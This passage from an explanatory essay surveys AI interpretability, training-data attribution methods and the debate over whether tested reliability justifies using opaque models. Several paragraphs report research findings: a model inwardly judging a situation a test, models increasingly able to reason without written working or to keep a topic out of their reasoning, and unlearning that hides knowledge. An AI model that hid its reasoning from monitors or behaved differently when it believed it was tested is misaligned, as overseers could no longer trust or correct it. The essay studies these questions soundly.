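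This reply concerns how many neurons are involved, not whether people can read them, and inneratom-ai has yet to publish a test of the 90% estimate. But the number matters to anyone who hopes to read a whole decision, because at one line for each of 286,000 neurons and fifty lines to a page, an account of a single token would fill more than 5,700 pages. Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, that account would resemble Weinberg's tape, in which each entry makes sense but the pattern is lost. Researchers avoid this problem by studying one behaviour at a time, as with Dallas, but they then have to know which behaviour to study.

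Another approach is to use a language model to interpret the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. They train the pair until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, which should happen only if the description carries much of the information. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written that it was.

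They also gave the tool to AI agents asked to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The agents could succeed even without access to that model's training data. This is about the best argument for ignoring the data, at least when the aim is to discover a fault rather than to find out who or what caused it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text can be informative because the usual design of language model has nowhere else to store intermediate results, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through it. But the text may not reflect the computation behind the answer, and models can now do more without it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,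 report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some of them faster than expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the models it had tested before. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

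### Models that people can read from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that nobody should use black boxes for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, if a readable model would do. She thought explaining the black box afterwards made matters worse. She reasoned that any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would *be* the model, and people could use it instead.

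Most people assumed that readable models were less accurate. Rudin denied that this was generally true, especially for tables of meaningful facts such as criminal records or loan files. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. On data from Florida, a rule short enough to memorise predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. The rule predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicted no arrest for everyone else.

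Rudin also had a general reason for optimism. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that one of them is simple. But this is also a problem for post hoc explanation, because explanations of the same case can contradict each other when they come from two equally accurate models. The explanation a bank gives a refused applicant may therefore depend on which model its training run happened to produce.

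Nobody can write a chatbot as three rules about age and arrests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, describes the most ambitious attempt so far to extend the idea to language. Its model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion weights. Near the end of its computation, Guide Labs inserted a layer in which thousands of units each stand for a named concept. The model's score for each possible next token is a plain sum:

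score of a token = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

If the token "goal" scored 3.0, for example, 2.1 of it might come from the concept "football", 0.6 from "news reports" and 0.3 from the remainder, which covers whatever the concepts leave out. Someone who switched off "football" at that layer would know in advance that the score would fall to 0.9. Nobody needs a separate method to estimate the contributions, because the model uses them to produce its output.

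A network will not organise itself around human concepts by default, so Guide Labs had to supply them. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and used a Mistral language model to attach about 500 million tags. They merged these tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to label the rest of the training text. They also trained Steerling to fill in masked words, so that masking a word to measure its effect gives the model a kind of input it was trained on.

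Steerling came within about 10% of the average test scores of open models of similar size built with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept layer makes up 4% of its weights. In smaller experiments across a thousandfold range of computation, making the model readable reduced performance only slightly. The loss did not grow with the model, and larger models kept more closely to the human concepts. These results are evidence that the loss can be small, but they do not establish Rudin's claim that there need be none, and they come from models much smaller than the leading ones.

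Steerling is also only partly readable. The sum shows that "football" contributed 2.1, but the billions of weights that determined how active "football" was are as hard to read as any others. Guide Labs claims only that people can get reliable answers to certain specified questions. A concept can also encode more than its name suggests, such as gender in a unit labelled "sports". Another company's model wrote the original tags, so the meaning of the labels depends partly on that model's training data.

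### From readable parts back to the data

Steerling can also point to training data for anything it writes, but only by searching for resemblance. The same kind of search ranked Cy's loan record first, even though that record had no effect.

Comparing a model before and after further training comes closer to showing how data shaped its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an automated auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in the model, including traits passed on by subliminal learning. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A similar comparison might test a bank's claim that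 it has removed Tom's record from its model. But the comparison shows what a whole round of training changed, so an engineer who wants to know which examples caused the change also needs data attribution.

Two projects in 2026 combined attribution with interpretability. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a weakness of ordinary influence functions, which tend to find training examples that share words with the output. An engineer worried about a cruel answer usually wants to know what made the model cruel, and the particular words matter less to her. Kowal and colleagues therefore choose a direction in the model's activations that stands for a trait, such as "evil", and ask which training examples strengthen it:

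influence on a concept = slope of the concept's activation × inverse of the Hessian × gradient of the example's error

This is the influence formula with the slope of the concept's activation where the slope of the output's error used to be.

To test it, they used four sets of training data, each half harmless and half bad. The bad half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, odd opinions or arithmetic mistakes. Training a model on such narrow material can make it behave badly in general. They ranked the examples by influence on "evil", removed those at the top, trained again, and had another model rate the answers. Removing the top examples made the answers much less evil, and training *only* on the top 10 to 20% could make them more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, the evil score was near 1 out of 100 after training on the full set and about ten times higher after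 training on the selected part. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every set.

In one case, the retrained model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence pointed to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

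Kowal and colleagues also tried a much faster method that measures only how strongly each example activates the concept, with no influence formula. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, which also requires calculating the inverse Hessian beforehand. The faster method did best on a collection of real conversations written by volunteers. Training on the 5% of the data it rated safest produced a model that followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes. Wrong sums do not look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse, so a method that relies on what the examples contain can miss them.

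These experiments trace a general trait to groups of examples, and retraining confirms the result. But they cover only further training on small datasets, and the engineer has to name the trait beforehand. For example, a bank could look for the records that made its model rate newcomers as riskier, but only if someone had already thought to check how the model treats newcomers.

In the other project, *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the origins of a mechanism. They studied *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ruth Kowalska" and "Ruth" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Kowalska". They applied the influence formula to the weights of one such head alone, and calculated how much each training example from the period when the heads form influenced how well the head did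 this job.

The most influential examples were repetitive: computer code, mathematical typesetting, database entries, and one meaningless string that repeated the letters "Aczg". The researchers then retrained four small models, with 14 to 160 million weights. When they left out the most influential examples, at most a tenth of the total, the heads formed late or weakly. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect. The models' general ability to learn from examples in their input rose and fell with the heads, a link researchers had long suspected but found hard to prove.

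In the end, though, the heads became about equally strong with or without the influential examples. They even began to form when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the data. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads are a "collective property" of the training text, and that particular examples mostly affect how soon they appear. The strings of "Aczg" therefore mattered a good deal halfway through training but very little by the end. An engineer could name the kind of text that speeds up this ability, but would find no small set of documents that the finished model's ability depended on.

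## The view that tested reliability is enough

A hospital may be unable to trace or explain what its AI system does and still have good evidence that the system is usually right. Some philosophers hold that such evidence is enough to justify relying on the system. They point out that people have always relied on things they could not explain, including much of medicine.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

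In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. In medicine, he argued, the results of careful trials are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain them. He gave the examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium, which they have used to steady patients' moods for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

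Some of those theories did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials proved them wrong. London concluded that where knowledge of causes is patchy, testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a simpler model over a more accurate one can lead to deaths. He argued that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task it has been tested on, however high its score. The testing should include data from several places and trials against ordinary care, and hospitals should keep checking the system afterwards.

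One of London's own examples shows how hard it is to specify the task. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as safer than average, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model whose figure for asthma people could see and correct. London replied that the network correctly predicted who would die under hospitals' usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care.

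This is a fair reply, but an accuracy test would not have revealed the danger. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that asthma patients rarely died. A trial in which doctors used the network to decide whom to admit could have exposed the problem, but it would have harmed some patients.

### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory called *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek had first proposed for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. A cancer specialist may then believe the dose that a program recommends, although nobody can follow the program's calculations. Evidence that the program is reliable can come from four sources:

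- *Verification and validation*: developers compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis*: they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only one of its simplifications.
- *Track record*: they look at how well systems designed, coded and run in this way have worked before.
- *Expert knowledge*: specialists in the field assess the system and its results.

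Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation cannot replace such evidence. Suppose a second program reports that the first one diagnosed skin cancer from the colour and shape of a mole. A doctor needs some reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. If a third program explained the second, the doctor would need a reason to trust that one too. Explanations therefore need testing as well, but this does not make them useless, and Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one more sign of reliability.

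A harder problem is that "most of the time" depends on which cases one counts. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medicine when it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work on new patients, or for doctors to decide well with its help. A slightly less accurate system may be more useful to a doctor if she knows when to overrule it.

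In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that trust comes in degrees and that people can add to the list of evidence, for example with measures of a system's uncertainty. They also expect doctors to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. That is sensible, but a system is most valuable when it is right and the doctor would have decided otherwise, and in those cases her judgment counts against the output. *Lost in digitalization* warns of the opposite failure, *automation bias*, in which people assume that the computer is right and the doctor's final say becomes a formality.

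### Letting something else supply the proof

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) sets a higher standard than Durán and Jongsma. Duede thinks success on test data usually falls short of what most sciences accept as justification. But scientists can use an opaque network to suggest an idea and then justify it by other means.

Mathematicians used a neural network in this way to study knots. They suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that comes from algebra, so they trained the network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They worked out which three measurements mattered most and wrote a formula, then found exceptions, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof does not use the network, so a fault in the network could not make the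 proof wrong.

Duede's other case is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of these quantities accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not thought any of the three were relevant. The researchers could then build them into the theory and judge it by the usual standards of geophysics.

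A bank that refuses a loan because of a network's score has no such second stage. Duede acknowledges that opacity matters when people treat a network's output as a finding in itself or base a high-stakes decision on it. The distinction therefore justifies using opaque networks in much of scientific work, but in very little of lending.

Astronomers who photograph black holes are in between, because the picture a network produced would itself be their scientific result. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but its data have so many gaps that very different pictures can fit them. Its official images have so far involved no machine learning. The astronomers are tempted to use it because they collect data faster than they can analyse them. For example, an image they published in 2025 used observations from 2021.

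*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers could rely on an opaque method under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and the astronomers must keep track of possible biases while they use the method. They must first test it on cases that other methods have already answered. If they then apply it to new cases, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

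The paper's model for this is a search for asteroids in pictures from the Hubble space telescope. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and a network trained on their work found 2,487 more, of which astronomers confirmed 1,701. Nobody had to know how the network recognised a trail, because an expert could look at the picture. Without that check, nearly a third of the new trails would have gone into the records unconfirmed. (Checking the network's finds does not show how many trails it missed.)

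A method called PRIMO has less support. It learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots what black holes might look like, then used what it learned to make an existing picture of one about twice as sharp. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* advises against relying on the extra detail, since no other method can confirm it. Where PRIMO agrees with the earlier picture, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulations assumed a black hole mass derived partly from the same observations.

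So the astronomers don't need an explanation of how a method works, but they need to know roughly where its training data came from to tell whether two methods are independent. Different training data do not guarantee independence, however. Scientific American reports that in 2014 Jeff Clune's team found abstract patterns that fooled neural networks, such as black and yellow stripes that a network classified as a school bus. The same patterns fooled networks trained on different data.

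### Faults that pass the tests

Pomerleau's driving network steered by the grass at the roadside, and it drove well until it reached a bridge, where there was no grass. More drives beside grass would not have revealed the problem, even though each one looked like further evidence of reliability.

Tests usually sample the conditions that the testers expect, so a model that relies on a shortcut will pass if the shortcut works in those conditions. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* gives an example from cosmology. A model learned to use a single simulated galaxy to estimate how much matter the universe contains, to within about 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and a model trained on the second set failed on the first.

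A defender of testing can reply that Pomerleau also found the fault by testing, and that London, too, wanted developers to look for the conditions in which a system breaks down. But Pomerleau ran those tests after the vehicle had swerved, which gave him a reason to look. Someone who had noticed how much grass the training images contained might have thought to try a road without any. Here too, general knowledge of the training data would have helped, even without a record of what each image contributed.

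### When the system changes after the test

The comparison with drugs does not hold for a system that keeps learning. An aspirin tablet made this year has the same active ingredient as the tablets in the trials. A model that has updated itself since its trial has different weights, and strictly speaking the trial tested only the old ones.

A reliabilist has to decide which process is supposed to be reliable. If it is the trained model, every update creates a new process with no track record. If it is the learning algorithm together with its supply of data, past success is some evidence of reliability, but only while new data resemble the old. That resemblance is doubtful when a system's own decisions affect what it learns next, as in the example with C and D.

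The obvious reply is to test again after each change. Suppose designers choose test cases at random from the kind the system will meet. Then

chance of passing every case = (1 − error rate)^number of cases

A system that errs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all 300 test cases right, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. If a version passes all 300, its designers can be fairly confident that it errs less than 1% of the time. They can run the same cases on the next version in minutes.

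Repeating the test weakens it, however. If a system produces a hundred versions that each err 1% of the time, about five will pass. Designers who keep only the versions that pass will also gradually select for success on those 300 cases, which themselves go out of date. New cases can take a long time to arrive. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it can learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid only by lending to some of them anyway.

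A lending model that changed every day would therefore change much faster than anyone could gather evidence about it. Retesting works much better for systems that change in batches and keep their weights frozen between tests. Regulators have begun to approve some planned changes in advance. Anyone who relies on tests alone has to limit how often the system may change.

### Reasons as well as results

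Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a black box problem at all. People usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as preventing discrimination, and they may be able to reach that goal without it. For example, a regulator can give a bank's model pairs of applications that differ only in birthplace and compare the scores.

Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also called *Against Interpretability*, repeats Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked for the reasons behind an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. Tracing an output to its training data likewise identifies a cause without justifying the output. If a bank tells a loan applicant that forty past borrowers' records led to her refusal, it has not shown that refusing her was right.

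Knowing the cause of a decision can show that it was wrong, though. If the refusal depended on a clerk's mistyped postcode, the bank had no good reason for it, however accurate the model is on average. The regulator's comparison also detects only the kinds of discrimination someone has thought to test for. Krishnan herself does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up interpretability.

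Other critics think patients need more than a reliable system. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months, until her granddaughter is born. A program recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. Her doctor knows that it is designed to maximize quality-adjusted years of life and that it does better on average than doctors, but he cannot say why it made this recommendation. It may have predicted that chemotherapy would make her suffer badly, or that she would die before the birth even with treatment. Or it may have given less weight to those months than she does, in which case she should ignore the recommendation. If her doctor just follows the program, he lets it determine what matters in her life, which Muralidharan and colleagues call machine paternalism.

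*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) and *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues) also distinguish justified belief from justified action. Durán and Jongsma agree that reliability alone does not justify treatment. When a program predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait because of the side effects, and both can say that they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma propose that such systems rank several treatments, and that doctors or the system add the risks, so that patients can choose. They think the lack of choice, rather than opacity, threatens patients' autonomy.

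That would largely answer Alice's complaint. If the program estimated how long she would live and how much she would suffer under each treatment, the hospital could test those estimates against earlier patients' outcomes, and she could weigh them herself. She would not need to know which patients' records had produced them. Muralidharan and colleagues likewise think revealing how the algorithm works would give patients the wrong sort of information.

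Tested reliability would be less help in a case that the computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi described to Scientific American. A network trained on old mammograms might detect signs of future cancer, unknown to doctors, in a woman who seems healthy. She would have to decide whether to have her breasts removed based on a probability. She could ask how often the network had been right about women like her, but nobody could tell which women were like her in the relevant way without knowing what signs the network had detected.

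## Do the calculations find the data that was responsible?

Suppose a bank's engineer calculates influence scores and gets a list of forty past borrowers whose records led to a refusal. She can't check the list by reading it, because a record can look relevant and have had no effect, as Cy's did. She could retrain the model without the forty records, but if that were practical for every refusal, she wouldn't need the scores. Researchers therefore test attribution methods on cases where they already know which data mattered or can feasibly find out. Those who think influence can be calculated expect the methods to do well on these tests, while those who think learning is opaque by nature have less reason to expect that.

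Many of these tests include a comparison with BM25, a keyword-search formula from the 1990s that needs little computation. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight than common ones. It doesn't use the model, so it would return the same list for a model that had never seen the texts. If an influence method finds relevant text no better than BM25 does, the extra computation is hard to justify.

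### Hiding a pattern and looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues made sure they knew which text had taught a model something by taking that text away. They chose four patterns of English grammar. A model that has learned them prefers

- "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself"
- "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore"
- "There are few cars" to "There are all cars"
- "Which girls ran?" to "Which ran girls?"

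For each pattern, they trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained the pattern. The collections had from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The models had 125 million weights for collections of up to 1.3 billion tokens and 356 million for the largest. A model got a pair right if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. With 5.6 billion tokens, the scores were:

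| Pattern | Trained on everything | Trained without the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| not … anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| There are few | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Which girls | 58.7% | 44.5% |

Without the relevant sentences, the model did little better than guessing, or worse, on three of the patterns. It still learned "There are few" almost perfectly, perhaps because the filter had missed some sentences and the pattern is easy. With only 68 million tokens of training data, the same deletion lowered its score on that pattern from 91.7% to 68.5%.

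The researchers kept only the test pairs that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, because the deleted text had evidently mattered there. They calculated how much each of five million training sentences influenced the correct sentence in a pair, then subtracted its influence on the incorrect one. For example, a training sentence that scores 0.9 on "himself" and 0.8 on "herself" gets only 0.1, because it mostly supports what the two test sentences have in common, while one that scores 0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.4. The next table shows what percentage of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern, again for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

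| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| himself / herself | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |
| not … anymore | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | below K-FAC |
| There are few | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | below K-FAC |
| Which girls | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | about the same as K-FAC |

K-FAC did best on every pattern, as expected, since it is the most faithful approximation in theory. BM25's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had identified sentences of the "himself" type by searching for words like "himself". BM25 also searches for matching words, and when it compares "The boy hurt himself" with "The boy hurt herself", "himself" is the only word left to search for.

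Some of the other figures are rough. The one for "anymore" is based on 33 test pairs. When the researchers checked their filter for "Which girls" by hand, only 62% of the sentences it picked out had the pattern, and it found only 62% of the sentences that had it. K-FAC may therefore have been right in some of the cases counted as mistakes on that pattern.

The subtraction requires a matching incorrect version of the output and someone who knows which version is correct. An engineer investigating a real answer often has neither. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked almost as well as the subtraction for "There are few" and "Which girls", but it found much less of the relevant text for the other two patterns.

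Facts were harder to trace than grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first among as many as 60 candidates in three different phrasings. They then deleted every sentence they could find that named both things in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that named only one, unless that name was very common. TrackStar did best at finding the deleted sentences that named both. Those sentences made up at most 35% of its top ten results for the main collection, and 26% for a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. BM25 did worse, but the subtraction again put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only "France" to search for, and BM25 improved a great deal when it could search for the whole correct sentence.

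The Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the facts in the test. The model trained without the relevant sentences still got 398 of them, or 60%, right. The filter may have missed unusual forms of some names, and deleting sentences about one city can help a model by removing a rival answer to questions about another. A model can also get a fact right by inferring it from related ones. Whatever the reason, a method that identified the deleted sentences as the source of those 398 answers would have failed the counterfactual test.

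### Text that helps without stating the answer

Earlier researchers had similar trouble with facts in much larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues, who used a relative of K-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. Documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. In the same year, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than their own method, TrackStar, at finding text that states a fact.

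These results count against influence methods only if the text that states a fact is also the text responsible for the model's answer, and it need not be. Suppose we ask a very simple model for the capital of Poland. It gives each city one point for every training sentence that mentions both the city and Poland, and one point for every sentence that calls the city a capital without naming a country.

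| City | Mentioned with Poland | Called a capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Kraków | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Berlin | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The model answers "Warsaw", although no sentence in its data states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. It would answer "Kraków" without the three sentences that call Warsaw a capital ("Rain fell in the capital, Warsaw"), so those sentences are responsible for the answer by the counterfactual test. But a judge looking for text that states the fact would mark them as errors, because they don't mention Poland.

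Chang and colleagues found signs of this in a real model. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding text that stated the fact, but training the model a little further on the text TrackStar had retrieved raised the probability of the right answer more than training it on BM25's did.

The best evidence that such text matters comes from a study of grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied fifteen grammatical patterns in models with 67 million weights, trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they ranked the training sentences by influence and selected the 60,000 most influential ones that did not contain the pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues' test would have counted each of these as a miss. Dai and colleagues then deleted the selected sentences and retrained from the same starting weights, with the remaining sentences in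 the same order.

Accuracy fell further than when they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. This happened for all fifteen patterns in all five models, and the extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy also fell less when they deleted 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. Five of the patterns were common enough for the researchers to delete 60,000 sentences that actually contained them, and accuracy fell less in that case too.

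The damage was also specific to the pattern. Deleting the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other patterns by 0.3. In one test, a model must choose between "themselves" and "itself" at the end of "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate…". The influential sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It has no distracting clause like the one about the couch, but it shows "themselves" agreeing with a plural subject.

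This is strong evidence that influence scores can find real causes that nobody would find by searching for the pattern. However, the evidence is about large groups, and Dai and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict how much accuracy will fall. The losses were generally largest for patterns that the models had barely learned, where a small effect in either direction can change many answers. The filters may also have missed some sentences that contained the patterns.

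Not every odd retrieval is a hidden cause. When Sindlinger and colleagues examined K-FAC's top ten sentences for facts in Wikipedia, 66% named only one of the two things in question. Many of those may have worked like the sentences about rain in Warsaw. But 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to a step in their calculation that puts all sentences on the same scale, which exaggerates the importance of a single name in a very short sentence. Only retraining the model could show which of the unexpected sentences affected its output.

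### When the calculation misses text it should find

In some tests, the methods missed text that must have been responsible. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a benchmark built from invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The researchers taught these facts to a language model with four billion weights. Since the facts existed nowhere else, the model could have learned them only from the documents the researchers wrote.

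With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC, the relative of K-FAC that Ruis and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK found almost nothing. BM25 did well throughout, because the invented names made the right documents easy to find by their words. (It would have much less to go on with loan records, which all contain the same few kinds of entry.)

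The researchers traced much of the failure to the measure of error. Language models usually train on an error that depends on p, the probability the model gives to the correct next word. For each word,

slope of the usual error = (1 − p) × slope of the log-odds error

where the log-odds error is −log(p / (1 − p)). If the finished model gives the correct word a probability of 0.99, the usual slope is a hundredth of the log-odds slope. Influence functions start from the slopes in the finished model, so the better the model has learned what a document taught it, the less influence the document seems to have.

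Averaging made this worse. Usually only a few words in a document carry the fact, and the standard methods average over all of them. For simple gradient similarity in one version of the test, the share of the right documents found was

| | Average of all words | Ten highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Usual error | 1% | 30% |
| Log-odds error | 35% | 100% |

Switching to the log-odds error also helped on an older benchmark of real facts, where the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. When TRAK used the usual error, removing the documents it picked lowered the model's accuracy by 8%. With the log-odds error, the drop was 40%. For EK-FAC, using the log-odds error and choosing the ten best words increased the drop from 30% to 46%, though the choice of words never altered a result on this benchmark by more than six points. Some of the earlier failures therefore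 came from a particular formula and can be corrected with a better one, so they are weaker evidence that learning cannot be traced.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from 2025, when Zachary Coalson and colleagues looked for the documents that made a small language model produce toxic text. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Each document's score had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common words like "the" and stray words in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues subtracted the influence on harmless outputs and penalised only about 2% of the words during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

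### Methods that disagree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* suggests that checking one method against another would often confuse an engineer. It compares twelve methods from four families, which rely on gradients, on the model's internal activations, on separate models that measure similarity of meaning, or on shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and had every method rank the same 1,000 documents for each output.

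Rankings from different families had little in common. In an easier test, the researchers picked two documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was reliably above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used similar meaning. Even these figures may overstate the agreement, because the test determines separately for each output whether a high score on one method goes with a high or a low score on the other. It would therefore count two exactly opposite rankings as perfect agreement.

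Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong, or that any of them is. A search for resemblance and an estimate of a counterfactual test measure different things, and their results can differ widely, as the example of Ana, Bo and Cy's records showed. So if a company reports "the most influential documents" without saying what it calculated, its customers learn very little.

It would help to have a warning when a score is likely to be wrong, because quality varies so much between runs. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the corrected method's correlation with retraining was 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only 0.28 for the Llama model at the highest. They have a partial solution for methods that follow the training path. They derived a formula that estimates the size of the error from treating nonlinear effects as linear. It does this for each example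 without retraining, and its estimates had correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors.

### Removing the data and rewriting it

If influential examples are responsible for a behaviour, removing them should weaken it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models' willingness to admit that they cannot answer. The researchers fine-tuned four language models, with one to seven billion weights, on instructions and responses. They then used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of examples that supposedly did most to encourage such admissions and the 2.5% that supposedly did most to discourage them. One of the encouraging examples asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that a fictional character doesn't have one.

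Deleting these examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects. Sometimes the behaviour changed in the wrong direction, and choosing examples by influence was not reliably better than choosing them at random. But when the researchers kept the instructions and replaced the responses with refusals to answer, the models admitted ignorance much more often. Rewriting the responses in the opposite direction made the models admit it less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

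Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good places to intervene even when reweighting the examples has little effect. This is useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but it doesn't show which data was responsible for an output. If a bank changed forty repayment records to defaults and its model then refused more people, this would not show that the original records had caused any refusals.

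This result is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' success at removing influential sentences. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one difference may explain much of the discrepancy. Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so they could delete sentences from all of the training data. Luo and colleagues started with models already trained on a vast amount of text, and deleted only fine-tuning data. If a model's tendency to admit ignorance comes mostly from the earlier text, deleting fine-tuning data cannot remove it. Kowal and colleagues did change behaviour by deleting fine-tuning examples, but the fine-tuning itself had created that behaviour.

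### How developers trace a fault in practice

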